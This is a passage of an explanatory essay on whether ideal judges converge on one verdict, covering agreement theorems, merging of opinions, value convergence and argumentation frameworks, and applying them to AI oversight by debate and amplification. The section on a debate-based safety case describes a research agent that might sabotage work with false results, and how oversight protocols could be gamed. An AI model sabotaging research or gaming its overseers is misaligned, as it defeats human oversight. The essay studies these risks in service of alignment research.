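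A vague question might have a judge-independent answer that doesn't help judges agree. Suppose a contract allows Eve to cancel her trip after a "long" delay. Competent judges will agree that five minutes isn't long and that a year is, but they may disagree about three weeks. Some philosophers think there is an exact point at which a delay becomes long, but that nobody can know where it is. Others think that borderline cases have no correct answer. On either view, careful judges may draw the line in different places. The contract's writers can prevent this by replacing "long" with "more than 14 days", which makes the question empirical, but a judge who chooses the number afterwards is deciding the case.

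Even for a subjectivist, some evaluative questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the judge. If what is good for Eve depends on what her ideal self would want, then Carol and Dan must set aside their own preferences when they decide where she should go. They can be right or wrong about what is good for her, just as they can about her passport. But if Eve has several ideal selves who want different things, there may be no single answer.

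Questions about what a whole city should do are harder, because no one person's desires settle them. Suppose one transit design costs £100 million less than another but adds 5 million hours to people's journeys. The cheaper design is better exactly when an hour is worth less than £20. Carol values an hour at £10 and chooses the cheaper design, while Dan values it at £30 and chooses the faster one. A moral realist, who believes in values independent of anyone's attitudes, can say that at most one of them is right. But neither has made a factual or logical error, so the realist must explain what else an ideal judge would need to find the right value. A subjectivist can say that each has correctly applied their own values. Carol and Dan would still agree on some choices, such as rejecting a design that cost more and made every journey longer.

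## The view that ideal reasoners who share evidence must agree

Carol and Dan saw the same evidence about Eve's passport and disagreed because they started from different probabilities. If they had started from the same ones, they might still have disagreed for a while, since each might have known things that the other didn't. But in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two such people must agree once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. This holds even if neither ever reveals the evidence behind their opinion. On this view, two ideal judges who give different verdicts have not yet fully shared their opinions.

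### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people who each assign a probability to the same event. His theorem says that the two probabilities are equal under these conditions:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either received private evidence.
- Each updates by Bayes' rule on whatever they have learned.
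- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows theirs, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The last condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 9, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob want the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the number. Bob learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each knows what the other's groups are. If the number is 1, Ann knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so her probability is 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.

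Each can already work out the other's opinion. Ann knows that the number is at most 3, so Bob must have the group {1,2,3,4} and a probability of 1/2. Bob knows that Ann has either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and her probability is 1/3 either way. They still disagree because their opinions aren't common knowledge. Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his opinion, because he thinks the number may be 4. If it were, Ann would have {4,5,6} and couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/2 or 0.

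A fact is common knowledge if it holds for every number in a set $C$, which is built up from the true number. Ann adds every number she can't rule out, then Bob adds every number he couldn't rule out if any of these were the true one, and they alternate in this way until there is nothing new to add. Starting from 1, Ann adds 2 and 3, Bob adds 4, Ann adds 5 and 6, Bob adds 7 and 8, and Ann adds 9. So before anyone speaks, the only common knowledge about the number is that it lies between 1 and 9.

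The proof takes only a few lines. The set $C$ is made up of complete groups of Ann's. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event $E$ is $q_A$, then $E$ has the probability $q_A$ within every one of those groups, and therefore within $C$ as a whole. $C$ is also made up of complete groups of Bob's, so

$$q_A = \Pr(E \mid C) = q_B.$$

The common prior enters here, because $\Pr$ has to be the same function for both of them.

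### Talking until nothing changes

Aumann's theorem describes people whose opinions are already common knowledge, and doesn't explain how they became so. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall their 1982 proof that people can get there by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. When the number is 1, Ann and Bob's conversation runs as follows.

| Announcement | What it establishes |
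|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | The number isn't 7, 8 or 9, since she would then have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | The number is at most 4, since with 5 or 6 he would now have said 0 |
| Ann: 1/3 | The number isn't 4, since she would now have been certain and said 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing new, and they agree |

Bob learns nothing new about the number from Ann's first announcement. He changes his mind when she repeats it, because by then he knows she has taken his answer into account.

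Such a conversation must end in agreement if there are finitely many possible states of the world. Each informative announcement rules out at least one state, so eventually the announcements reveal nothing new. Both opinions are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they must be equal.

Two rational people can announce almost any sequence of probabilities before they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe a pair who each announce 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. Another pair can repeat two different numbers for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. *Rational Dialogues* proves that any finite list of announcements can begin a rational conversation, except that if one person claims to be certain, the other must immediately agree. So the transcript of a long argument between two judges can't show that either is irrational, unless one claimed certainty and the other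 still disagreed. It also can't show that matching verdicts are final.

Judges can make some errors in processing information and still be unable to agree to disagree. Geanakoplos (1989) identified exactly which errors allow this, and the conditions are weaker than requiring the tidy groups in the example.

### The same facts and a different prior

Suppose now that Bob thinks the machine favours 3 and gives it twice the weight of any other number. Ann still treats all nine numbers as equally likely, and each knows the other's prior. The number is again 1.

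Ann says 1/3. Bob has the possibilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights 1, 1, 2 and 1, so he says 3/5. Ann repeats 1/3, which tells Bob that the number isn't 4. He is left with 1, 2 and 3, and their weights give

$$\frac{2}{1+1+2} = \frac12.$$

Both now know only that the number is 1, 2 or 3. Ann will say 1/3 and Bob 1/2 however long they continue. Their opinions are common knowledge and follow from Bayes' rule, so neither can learn anything from the other that would close the gap. The proof no longer applies because $\Pr(E \mid C)$ is 1/3 under Ann's prior and 1/2 under Bob's.

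### Agreement without pooled evidence

People with a common prior can reach agreement without sharing all their useful evidence. Aumann gives the example of two people who each toss the same coin in private, having started out thinking every bias equally likely. One gets heads and the other tails, so they announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. If each knows that the other tossed once, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. But someone who had tossed three heads and a tail would also announce 2/3. If the other person had tossed a single tail, the combined evidence would be three heads and two tails, which supports 4/7. The announcements are the same in both cases, so they don't show how much evidence each person has. Further rounds would bring the two people to the same number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the number supported by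 all their tosses together.

Two reasoners can agree on a probability of 1/2 even when their combined evidence would settle the question. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees only the first, Bob sees only the second, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, so her probability is 1/2. Bob's is too, for the same reason. Their agreement is common knowledge, and however often they announce their probabilities, neither will change. But if Ann said "heads" and Bob said "tails", both would know that the coins don't match.

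In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet worked out when two people can have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event are equal. In essence, it must be common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event happened, as with the coins. The forum essay *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 result, contrasts announcing opinions with pooling all the information. Both procedures end in agreement. In the nine-number example they also lead to the same probability, because Ann's and Bob's groups overlap in {1,2,3} and the announcements narrow the possibilities to exactly that set. With the coins, announcing opinions leaves both people at 1/2, while pooling the information makes them certain.

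Two judges reviewing a research project could be in the same position as the people with the coins. One reads the data, the other reads the code, and the fault is visible only when someone compares the two. If both judges honestly report even odds that the project is sound, their agreement is no evidence that they have found everything relevant. A debater who has seen both could show them the mismatch.

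### How long agreement takes

A conversation that always ends might still last longer than a lifetime. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this was why honest and rational people disagree, and proved the opposite. He asks only for approximate agreement. Two people $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree if the probability that their estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. If they share a prior and announce their estimates in turn, they get there after at most

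$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. Agreement within 1/4 with a probability of at least 3/4 takes no more than 64 messages, and agreement within 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9 takes no more than 1,000. The amount that each person knows doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof tracks the average of the squares of their estimates, over all the ways the world might be. When Ann announces her estimate $a$, Bob forms a new estimate $b$ that takes it into account. Because he now knows everything that $a$ conveys,

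$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \mathbb{E}[a^2] = \mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

Until they $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree, the right-hand side is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. The square of a probability can't exceed 1, so the increases must stop within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

Instead of sending exact numbers, Ann and Bob can each imagine an onlooker who hears every message but has no private evidence, and say only whether their own estimate is well above the onlooker's, well below it or close to it. This takes two bits a message and increases the bound by a constant factor. Aaronson also extends the result to panels of $N$ people. If they pass messages through a network in which nobody is more than $d$ steps from anyone else, the number of messages they need grows in proportion to $Nd^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$.

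Aaronson also shows how unusual a rational conversation would look. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps a little more or less depending on what else he knows. Most people in her position would hope to move him only to 10% or 15%.

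Doing the calculations is much harder than sending the messages. Aaronson describes a method that lets people with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation so well that no observer could tell the difference. Its running time doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, that quantity is 262,144, and Aaronson concedes that the method isn't practical.

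The bound also doesn't show that the agreed estimate is accurate. Aaronson calculates the chance of agreement from the shared prior, so he proves that both people expect to agree when they start the conversation. They may not agree if their prior gave the actual state of the world a probability close to zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists when the agreed estimate is approximately correct among the questions that Aaronson's result leaves open.

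### Learning from the same stream of evidence

An older theorem does not require a common prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who watch the same endless sequence of events will come to agree about its future if their priors are compatible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states this condition as absolute continuity. Carol's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Dan's if she gives probability zero to every event to which he gives probability zero. She is then certain that their forecasts will merge, and if the condition also holds the other way round, so is he. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the two-way condition more simply as agreement about which events are possible.

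Suppose Carol and Dan watch someone toss a coin of unknown bias. Carol starts out treating every bias as equally likely, so she gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. Dan starts out as if he had shared Carol's view and then seen one head and seven tails, so he gives it a 20% chance. Neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1.

| Tosses so far | Heads | Carol's chance of heads next | Dan's chance of heads next |
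|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 58% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Suppose that Carol is certain the coin is fair, and Dan is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each rules out the long-run result that the other expects, and no number of tosses will change either's mind. The condition can also hold in only one direction. If Dan instead gives half his probability to a fair coin and spreads the rest over all biases, he leaves open every possibility that Carol does. If the coin is fair, he will come to agree with her. If it actually lands heads 60% of the time, he will learn this, but Carol will remain certain that it is fair.

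The theorem guarantees merging in a strong sense, covering every event about the whole future and not just the next toss, so merging can fail more easily than one might think. Suppose Carol is certain that the coin is fair, while Dan spreads all his probability smoothly over the possible biases. If the coin is fair, Dan's forecast for the next toss converges to Carol's. But Carol will always be certain that the share of heads will settle at exactly one half, while Dan will always give that outcome zero probability.

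Bayes' rule doesn't supply compatible priors. In a later paper on how often merging fails, Miller and Sanchirico conclude that updating alone tells us very little about what people will come to believe, and that any useful theory of learning has to restrict their beliefs from outside. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando studies merging between people with limited computing power who agree about which streams of data are random. She interprets this as agreement about which regularities to expect in nature, so here too, convergence depends on something people already share.

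Other work makes the theorem more robust. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends it to some cases where people are unsure of the evidence itself, as when they glimpse a coin in poor light. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version that doesn't mention priors. If two forecasters keep publishing probabilities for the whole future, their forecasts converge unless events discredit at least one of them.

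None of these theorems gives a single time by which every pair of judges must agree, and many questions, such as whether Lizzie Borden was guilty, have only a finite amount of evidence.

### Do the desires of rational people converge?

The theorems so far concern beliefs, so they don't apply to the dispute over the transit system, in which Carol and Dan agree about the costs and journey times but disagree about how much an hour is worth. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made a comparable claim about desires. He held that there are any reasons to act only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and that we have some grounds for confidence that they would.

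*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out Smith's definition of full rationality. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has desires that form a coherent and justified whole. The definition doesn't list any desires that a rational person must have. If it did, convergence would be true by stipulation and of little interest.

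Smith's view allows for differences of taste. He prefers beer and someone else prefers wine, but both can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to visit the wine bar. He therefore treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances, and claims that rational people would agree about what to want in each set of circumstances. Sobel replies that ideals can't be treated this way. Someone who dislikes spinach may be happy to eat it if they ever come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. For full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and then share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks morality requires, such as always dressing fashionably.

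Sobel rejects both of Smith's claims, that reasons require convergence and that convergence is likely. If reasons required convergence, discovering a single rational being with different desires would mean that nobody had a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. Sobel finds this impossible to take seriously. Smith's main evidence that convergence is likely was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. But much of that agreement came from arguments with factual mistakes, from speakers who were persuasive for other reasons, or from people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Some of it left out people who were in no position to object, and a great deal relied on religious authority. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of accurate and logical arguments, and Sobel doubts that there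 are such cases in history.

Smith has since given up his original argument. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find good grounds to reject them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could accept. We could say which of them started from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, which their convergence was supposed to establish.

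Smith now argues for a smaller area of agreement. He holds that agents, like parasites, can be better or worse examples of their kind, and that an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. Interference by others, or by the agent's own later self, threatens that reliability. He concludes that every possible ideal agent wants everyone to have the ability to learn and to satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere when they use that ability.

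This claim is more modest, but it makes having these two desires part of being an ideal agent, which the 1994 definition avoided. Someone who doesn't accept that standard of agency has no reason to expect the convergence. The claim also wouldn't settle the transit dispute. Smith's ideal agents weigh their desires by strength, so Carol and Dan could both want to help every passenger while Carol still values an hour at £10 and Dan at £30.

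### Agreement theorems in AI alignment

Several researchers have applied the agreement theorems to people and AI systems. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, must agree within $\varepsilon$ on each of $M$ objectives with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nayebi proves that the amount of communication required grows with the number of objectives and agents, and that no amount of rationality or computing power removes this requirement. A developer would therefore have to choose a manageable set of objectives before seeking agreement on them.

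*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumptions about the agents. A real person can't update a prior over every possible state of the world, so the paper instead requires agents to be calibrated, which anyone can check against a record of outcomes. For example, a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of it.

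Ordinary calibration isn't enough for agreement. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Bob says 50% every day, and Ann says 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated, yet they disagree every day. But it rains every time Ann says 100%, so if Bob hears her and still says 50%, his forecasts for those days are badly calibrated. Collina and colleagues require each party to stay calibrated given what the other has just announced. This forces Bob to change his forecast and gives bounds like Aaronson's without a common prior. The reasoning is similar too, because each round of serious disagreement lets someone reduce their average error, which can't fall below zero.

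A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), addresses the problem of the two coins. The first paper's results guarantee that the parties agree, but not that their agreement pools what they know. The follow-up adds conditions under which it does, and the amount of communication its protocols need doesn't depend on how much data each party holds. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives reasons for caution about how broadly such results apply. In its version, the parties announce which action they think is best. It proves that the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the number of bits needed to solve their problem rises. It also proves that the conditions in earlier work limit that number to a constant, which means those conditions hold where the parties needed to tell each other little.

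These results suit a doctor and a diagnostic model that assess thousands of patients whose outcomes are later recorded. But debate and amplification are meant for questions whose answers may never be known. For example, nobody can calibrate a judge's opinions on whether a city should have built a different transit system, because there is no record of outcomes to compare them with. For such questions, agreement again requires the common prior that calibration was supposed to replace.

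### Is a common prior a demand of rationality?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the late 1960s that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different opinions. If he is right, Carol's 50% and Dan's 20% can't both be ideal unless one of them knows something the other doesn't.

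Aumann was less sure. He noted that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's judgment disagree strongly about probabilities. But he didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

Aaronson argues for a common prior by asking where different priors could come from. If someone attributes theirs to their upbringing, then before that upbringing they had the same prior as everyone else, and they disagree now because they had different experiences, which count as evidence. Tracing the difference back far enough leaves only something like a difference in genes. And it's hard to be confident in an opinion if you know you would hold the opposite one with different DNA.

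This is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't produce a common prior. Ann may accept that it's an accident that she treats all nine numbers alike and that Bob favours 3. To revise her probability in light of this, she needs a further prior about how likely each of their priors was to be the right one. Bob needs one too, and nothing guarantees that the two would match. Ann's and Bob's present priors already obey the laws of probability, and both of them update correctly. If rationality requires no more than this, a common prior is an extra assumption.

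If the uniqueness thesis were true, rationality would require ideal judges to share a prior, because only one set of probabilities would be rational for a judge with no evidence. Permissivists reject the thesis, and they can do so while accepting every theorem in this section. Aumann's and Aaronson's results assume a shared prior, so they can't show that ideal judges must have one, and the merging theorem allows priors to differ.

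Within amplification, the assumption is sometimes reasonable. Copies of Hugh are the same person, so two of them would give different probabilities for the same sub-question only if they had seen different things, and they could resolve the difference by exchanging estimates. Hugh and somebody else might disagree even if they had seen the same things. A developer could prevent this by telling both judges to start from the same figure, such as the share of all passports that arrived in time last year. But that share might be different for passports from the same office, or for those that people applied for in the same month, so the developer would have to choose which figure to give them.

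## The view that no single verdict is needed

A developer who gives two judges the same starting figure partly decides their verdict. This is a defect only if oversight is supposed to match a verdict that exists before anyone makes such choices. Some writers deny that oversight has to do this. They suggest improving the judge in small steps, choosing an ideal judge and taking responsibility for the choice, letting the verdict vary with the person it serves, or allowing the procedure to return several answers or none.

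### Improving the judge by small steps

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that one person's idealised selves may diverge. A commenter on the essay, probably Paul Christiano, who introduced HCH, defends a weaker form of idealisation. In his reply, Carlsmith credits the commenter with a 2012 post that sketched an idealisation process in detail. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) fits that description, but this evidence is circumstantial.

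The comment accepts that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness, but defends it as a heuristic. People who are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good. They can often describe a version of themselves without those pressures whom they would trust more, and who could choose the next improvement better than they can. The process is a chain

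$$s_0 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to \cdots$$

in which $s_0$ is the judge today, and each arrow means that the judge on the left approves of becoming the judge on the right. This is a stricter test than approval afterwards, which the brainwashed paperclip maximiser would give, because no ordinary person would approve the brainwashing beforehand.

The chain can lead to different final judges. An exhausted Eve might approve either a month's rest or a month of reading about distant countries, and the two resulting Eves might approve different next steps. Each judge can also approve the next even though the first would not approve the last. An altruist might agree to read more widely, and the better-read altruist might agree to read a novel that turns altruists into egoists, although the original altruist would have refused. Requiring $s_0$ to approve every later judge directly would prevent this, but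 $s_0$ lacks the knowledge that made the improvements worthwhile.

The comment concedes that the heuristic loses its value after a few steps, once people have dealt with their most urgent and obvious problems. They then face hard questions about which idealisations are best, and eventually about what is good. The comment also concedes that even the apparently simple steps are value-laden. A person has conflicting desires, and a month's rest may strengthen Eve's desire for quiet relative to her desire for adventure. The effect is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who has power over the later ones. The comment concludes that no idealisation is "really a free lunch".

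The early steps may still be enough for a developer. Judges who have slept, have time to read and can look things up are better than tired judges without sources, and a developer can act on this without knowing what the last judge in the chain would be like. Christiano set a similarly modest standard in his 2012 post, which formalised what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, specifying a goal by describing a process for arriving at it. Christiano thought only that pursuing his version without restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

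### Choosing an ideal and owning the choice

Carlsmith found the small steps reasonable and agreed that people might defer to the judges they lead to. In his own proposal he goes further and denies that an ideal self has authority over a person, even if every idealisation leads to the same one. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

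Carlsmith borrows the terms "passive" and "active" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone with a passive view of ethics always tries to match an existing standard, while someone with an active view accepts that some choices help to set the standard. He argues that a purely passive view can leave you without an answer. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation. But if you were going to do whatever you should, the rule is circular. Hugh runs into the same circularity when he repeats the machine's reply. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desires can avoid it, since a desire may arise without anyone choosing it.

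He illustrates the alternative with a ghost version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He would trust its advice. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, consulting anyone who has ever lived, trying out changes to its own mind and building a civilisation. As the ghosts become stranger, he becomes less sure that they still speak for him. He treats them as advisers and accepts that choosing whom to listen to is up to him, rather than looking for a rule that fixes where to stop deferring.

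Under this proposal, HCH's designers would admit that they chose Hugh and the length of his working day, and would defend those choices openly. But if a choice creates the standard, there is no earlier standard by which the choice could be wrong, and Carlsmith concedes that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. The essay is also about one person deciding what to value, and a person's freedom to choose their own ideal self does not give a developer the right to choose one for a million users.

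### One verdict for each person served

The answer might depend on the user. Julian Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, rejects the argument that a truthful AI would solve alignment by telling anyone who asked what the right thing to do is. Michael thinks developers would still lack a training signal for what a particular person should do, even if debate reliably led to the conclusions a dedicated and thoughtful person would reach.

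He separates the overseer, who judges the AI's work, from the principal, the person the AI works for. Overseers can share reasonable norms for truthfulness, so one set of standards for evidence about passports is enough for everyone. But principals value different things. A debater who doesn't know whether Eve wants rest or novelty can't tell whether the noise at a beach resort is worth mentioning, so no single debater can serve all principals. To train at scale, developers also need an AI model of whoever gives the feedback. One model might be enough for overseers who share norms, but a model of principals would have to cover a range of people, and the people who use the system later may not resemble those who helped to train it.

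Making verdicts relative to the principal removes one kind of conflict, since "Bali for Eve" and "Alaska for Frank" are compatible, but it doesn't guarantee one verdict for Eve. What she says may differ from what she wants, which Michael calls the specification gap. She might ask for the cheapest flight but mean the cheapest one that doesn't leave at four in the morning. She can correct this if she gives the feedback herself. But what she thinks she wants may differ from what she would want on reflection, which is the idealization gap. Feedback from her ideal self would close this gap, but that self doesn't exist, and Michael says nobody knows how to close it.

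He proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, a non-expert uses an oversight method to supervise an AI, and researchers check whether the non-expert then performs as well as an expert. For example, a judge who hasn't read a short story might hear a debate about it, and researchers would compare the judge's performance with that of people who have read it. Specification sandwiching starts with a naive principal, who can judge only immediate preferences and writes a specification of what they want. Another AI then guides the principal through reflection, and the principal revises the specification. The researchers train a system to follow the revised version, using debate or a similar method to check its work.

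The new experiment has no equivalent of the story that determines the right answers in the ordinary one. When an audience member asked how researchers would know that the revised specification was better, Michael said that the principal should be able to look back and see that they had been mistaken. He accepted that a manipulated person might say the same. He hopes researchers can identify when people say this wrongly and design the process to avoid those circumstances.

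That hope depends on telling manipulation from learning, and the principal's approval at the end isn't enough to tell them apart, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser's approval wasn't. Researchers could get some independent evidence by taking similar people through different processes of reflection. If the revised specifications varied more between processes than between people, the process would be determining much of the result.

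### Returning several answers, or none

A procedure could also report a conflict without resolving it. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a precise account of how to do this. His framework uses only a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which, without considering what they are about.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Write $F(S)$ for all the arguments that the set $S$ defends. The cautious outcome, which Dung called the grounded extension, comes from starting with nothing and applying $F$ repeatedly:

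$$\varnothing,\quad F(\varnothing),\quad F(F(\varnothing)),\ \dots$$

The first application of $F$ accepts every argument that nothing attacks, the next adds whatever those arguments defend, and so on. With finitely many arguments, the sequence must stop at a set that $F$ leaves unchanged, called the grounded extension. There is always exactly one, because no step involves a choice. Preferred extensions, of which there may be several, can include more arguments. Each is a set that contains no internal attacks, defends all its members and can't grow without losing one of these properties.

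Suppose the passport office's records and a clerk's memory conflict.

- $A$: the records are right, so the passport left on Monday, and the clerk is mistaken.
- $B$: the clerk is right, so the passport left on Tuesday, and the records are mistaken.
- $C$: the passport never left the office.
- $D$: the passport will arrive by Friday.

| Attacks | Cautious outcome | Bold outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ attack each other | Accepts neither | $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ |
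| The same, and a courier's receipt $R$ attacks $B$ | $\{R, A\}$ | $\{R, A\}$ |
| $A$ and $B$ attack each other, both attack $C$, and $C$ attacks $D$ | Accepts none | $\{A, D\}$ and $\{B, D\}$ |
| Three arguments attack one another in a circle | Accepts none | Only the empty set |

Caution can still lead to a verdict, as the receipt example shows. Nothing attacks $R$, so it is accepted. It defeats $B$, the only opponent of $A$, so $A$ is accepted too. Dung proved more generally that if every chain of attackers, attackers of attackers and so on ends, the cautious outcome is also the only bold one. Similarly, HCH has a single verdict when every chain of questions ends.

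The advantage of the cautious outcome is that judges who recognise the same arguments and attacks will reach it whatever their temperaments. Its drawback is clearest in the third row, where both bold outcomes include the claim that the passport will arrive by Friday, but the cautious outcome doesn't because it leaves open the choice between Monday and Tuesday. A compromise is to accept whatever appears in every bold outcome, which here gives $D$. But this assumes that at least one of the two sources is right, since nothing supports $D$ if the records and the clerk are both unreliable.

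Judges must also agree about which arguments attack which. In the transit dispute, Carol would say that the argument that one design saves money defeats the argument that the other saves time, and Dan would say the reverse. The two arguments might seem to attack each other, but Carol and Dan would each draw the attack in only one direction, so their diagrams would differ and each would have its own single outcome.

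Abstention also creates an incentive problem. If any objection counts as an attack, a debater who is about to lose can force a standoff by raising a weak objection that conflicts with the opponent's best argument. The judge can prevent this only by rejecting weak objections, which again requires judging the arguments themselves.

### What a debate-based safety case requires

How much uniqueness does a developer actually need? Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, offer a way to find out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days, and that might sabotage the research by producing false results. The company trains it by debate and keeps it in an offline datacentre.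 The argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought the agent to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
- In every such equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
- Because training continues during use, the error rate never rises above a slightly larger fraction $\varepsilon$.
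- An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

All of these claims allow for multiple equilibria, provided that each has a low enough error rate, and none requires all judges to produce identical verdicts. Suppose a company trains two agents with different judges, and each agent is wrong on at most 1% of the same set of questions. If every question has one correct answer, the agents can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most 2%. The safety case therefore doesn't assume that judges agree, but it implies that acceptable judges must lead to nearly the same answers.

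Buhl and colleagues also allow a debate to end without an answer. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. If small changes in those probabilities would change the result, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues regard this as safe, though the protocol would be of little use if it happened often. They are stricter about the agent's finished papers, which the company uses only if several separate debates all find them true. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass all five of five debates once in 100,000 times. A bias shared by all the judges would make that chance much higher.

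The remaining errors are tolerable because sabotage would take many bad actions. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% will take one bad action on average, which is unlikely to matter if successful sabotage needs at least 20. Each error is assumed to be as harmful as a hostile agent can make it.

This argument avoids the need for a single verdict partly by excluding the questions on which ideal judges seem most likely to differ. Honesty here means giving correct answers, and questions that involve value judgments are left out. For a question such as which transit system to build, an error rate has no meaning until someone decides what counts as an error. The exclusion may be hard to maintain, because a second copy of the system, which can talk to staff but can't run code, helps them prioritise research directions. Choosing between a quick result and a more lasting one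 depends at least partly on what the company values.

Buhl and colleagues don't claim that developers could make a strong argument of this kind with current methods. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure, even in a technical field where they think moral and emotional biases matter less.

### Training with judges who disagree

In the safety case, an AI model simulates the human judge. It can simulate an average of several people's judgments or a sample from them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Disagreement between two acceptable judges is also systematic, even if neither is wrong.

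Suppose 60% of acceptable judges think that a three-week delay is "long" under Eve's contract, and 40% think it isn't. Each debate goes to a judge drawn at random, and the winner gains 1 point while the loser loses 1. A debater who argues "long" gains on average

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2.$$

A model trained to maximise its score will learn to answer "long" every time, so its answers won't reflect the minority view. The panel now acts as a single judge with fixed probabilities, and the minimax argument applies to the average score. Training therefore again produces a single verdict, and whoever chose the panel has determined it. If the developer recruits different people and the split becomes 40 to 60, the model will learn the opposite answer.

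The developer can preserve the disagreement by asking the model for the share $p$ of judges who would say "long". Suppose the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ when the judge says "long" and $p^2$ when the judge doesn't. If 60% of judges say "long", the average penalty is $0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. The model then learns to report the split and leaves the decision to the user.

Averaging the judges' values can also fail to settle the choice. Carol's £10 and Dan's £30 average to £20 an hour, the figure at which the two transit designs are equally good, so a third judge's opinion would decide the matter.

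Breaking a question into parts can even reverse the majority's view. Suppose Eve can travel only if her passport arrives and she gets a visa. Three equally acceptable judges give these answers.

| Judge | Will the passport arrive? | Will she get a visa? | Can she travel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | Yes | No | No |
| Gita | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

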